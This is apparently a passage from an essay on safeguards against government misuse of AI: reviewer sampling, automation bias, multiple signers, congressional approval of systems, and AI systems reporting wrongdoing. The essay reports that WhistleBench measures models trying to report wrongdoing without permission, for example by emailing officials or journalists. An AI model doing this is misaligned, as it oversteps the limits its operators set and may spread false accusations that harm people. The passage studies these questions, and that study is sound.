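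Reviewers also need time, which is expensive. Spending half an hour on each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly notices would have required about 270 full-time reviewers. A cheaper method is to check a random 2 percent thoroughly. If a tenth of all notices were wrong, the 400 in the sample would include about 40 wrong ones, enough to reveal the flaw within a week. But if a ruler used the system to harass forty critics, a 2 percent sample would have a 45 percent chance of missing all of them. Sampling is good enough for routine payments, but somebody should read every file before the state detains or prosecutes a person.

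A reviewer without the authority to stop a decision can only complain, as Colleen Taylor did about Robodebt. Decisions should wait for the reviewer's approval, and managers should not be able to pass a rejected file to a more compliant reviewer. Personal liability also helps. In "Accountability and Automation Bias" (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people who had to answer for their performance or accuracy made fewer automation bias errors. But officials who can be punished for approving a bad decision, and never for blocking a good one, have a reason to reject anything doubtful.

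Adding signers is less useful than it seems. "Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?" (2000), by the same researchers and Barbara Rosenblatt, compared pairs with people working alone. The pairs were just as likely to follow wrong advice from an automated aid and to miss problems the aid had missed.

Signers who all rely on one AI summary will all miss the problem whenever the summary omits the crucial fact. Suppose it does so in 30 percent of unlawful cases, and that otherwise each signer independently has a 60 percent chance of noticing the problem. A signer who reads the original file has the same chance even when the summary omits the fact.

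| Signers | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---|
| One with the summary | 42% |
| Three with the summary | 66% |
| Ten with the summary | 70% |
| Two with the summary and one with the original file | 84% |

One person who reads the original file strengthens the check more than seven extra people who read only the AI summary. For grave decisions, about three signers should be enough if they have different superiors and at least one works without the summary. Each should be able to block the decision and should record a reason before seeing what the others decided, so that nobody relies on the others to do the work.

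### Approval by Congress

Reviewers see individual decisions, but the choice of AI system affects every decision. O'Keefe therefore proposes that Congress approve the systems themselves. Congress would first list Protected Use Cases, areas of government work where AI could seriously harm liberty. These might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home. Congress would then ban AI from these areas by default, with exceptions for testing and for narrow systems unlikely to displace many officials.

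To use a more capable system there, the president would have to submit a detailed plan describing the model, its safeguards, its permitted users and its test results. Congress could demand changes before passing an ordinary law to approve the plan. Officials who deliberately used an unapproved system would face civil and criminal penalties, as would vendors who deliberately helped them.

O'Keefe gives the example of a system that combines mortgage applications, security camera footage, intelligence, and data bought from companies to find possible crimes and recommend prosecutions. It might find thousands of real crimes, but a president could have it examine opponents closely and ignore allies. Opponents could rarely prove in court that the government had singled them out, so checking the system before its first use is especially valuable.

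The main objection is that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. O'Keefe proposes giving it a research office with separate majority and minority staff, so that each party has experts it trusts. Gridlock would leave the ban in place, which protects liberty but could also keep useful systems out of government for years. The opposite danger is that the president's party controls both houses and approves whatever the president wants. A later Congress would need a new law to withdraw the approval, and two thirds of each house to override a veto. O'Keefe suggests expiry dates for particularly risky systems. They should probably be standard, because the president would then need a new majority in Congress to keep a system, and Congress wouldn't have to override a veto to remove it.

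### Should AI systems report wrongdoing?

Even an approved system may receive an unlawful order, and few insiders may be left to leak it. Some researchers therefore want AI systems to be able to report wrongdoing themselves. Agrawal and colleagues created WhistleBench, which measures how often models try to do this without permission, for example by emailing an official or a journalist. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should be able to report the organisations that make or deploy them, but only under fixed rules.

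Their procedure has four parts:

1. The system monitors events for breaches of the rules.
2. It reports a suspected breach through an authorised channel, normally starting with the organisation's own compliance staff.
3. Investigators check that the report is coherent and consistent with reliable evidence.
4. The procedure conceals the reporter's identity and provides penalties for abuse.

If the compliance staff fail to act, the report can go to an independent auditor and then to a regulator. In urgent cases the system may skip the compliance staff. Slavkovik and colleagues treat reports about private users separately, because people have a strong claim to privacy, especially at home.

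An AI system could be well placed to report abuses because it may see every file in a department and has no career to lose. But most of its reports could be false. Suppose a government's systems handle ten million files a year, ten of which contain a serious abuse. A system that reported nine of the ten, and wrongly reported one in 10,000 of the rest, would produce nine true reports and about 1,000 false ones. Investigators could probably manage a thousand confidential reports, but a thousand false accusations sent to newspapers would ruin reputations and teach editors to ignore the system. An enemy could also plant forged documents to trigger a report.

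The law on automated reporting is unsettled too. A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, but Slavkovik and colleagues ask whether it covers engineers who set up a system to report breaches automatically. It is also unclear who would be liable for a false report.

Reporting first to internal compliance staff is sensible for ordinary misconduct but a poor choice when the head of the agency ordered the abuse. In government, serious reports should go at the same time to an auditor outside the executive, and the agency must be unable to switch the reporting off. Congress could require this before approving a system. O'Keefe suggests other AI systems might handle some of the reporting.

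### Matching the remedies to the sources

Each remedy restores only part of what AI substitution removes.

| Remedy | Source of independence it helps restore | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Models from different companies | Separate recruitment | The models learn from much of the same data |
| A specification for each institution | Professional duty | Whoever tests the model may share the ruler's interests |
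| A company's right to refuse | Conscience | A rival may accept the work |
| Sign-off by one person | Fear of prosecution, individual conscience and career | The signer may simply trust the model |
| Sign-off by people with different superiors | The number of people a ruler needs | A few signers cannot strike like a thousand workers |
| Approval by Congress | Separate selection of those in power | One party may control both branches |
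| Test panels drawn by lot | Selection by lot | The majority may be wrong |
| Authorised reports by AI systems | Leaks | False reports, and control of the channel |

None of these remedies restores local ties, since an official in the capital who approves a machine's orders may know nobody in the place those orders affect. Governments can keep the restraint those ties provide only by keeping people, some of them local, in the jobs where it matters, such as policing protests and carrying out evictions.
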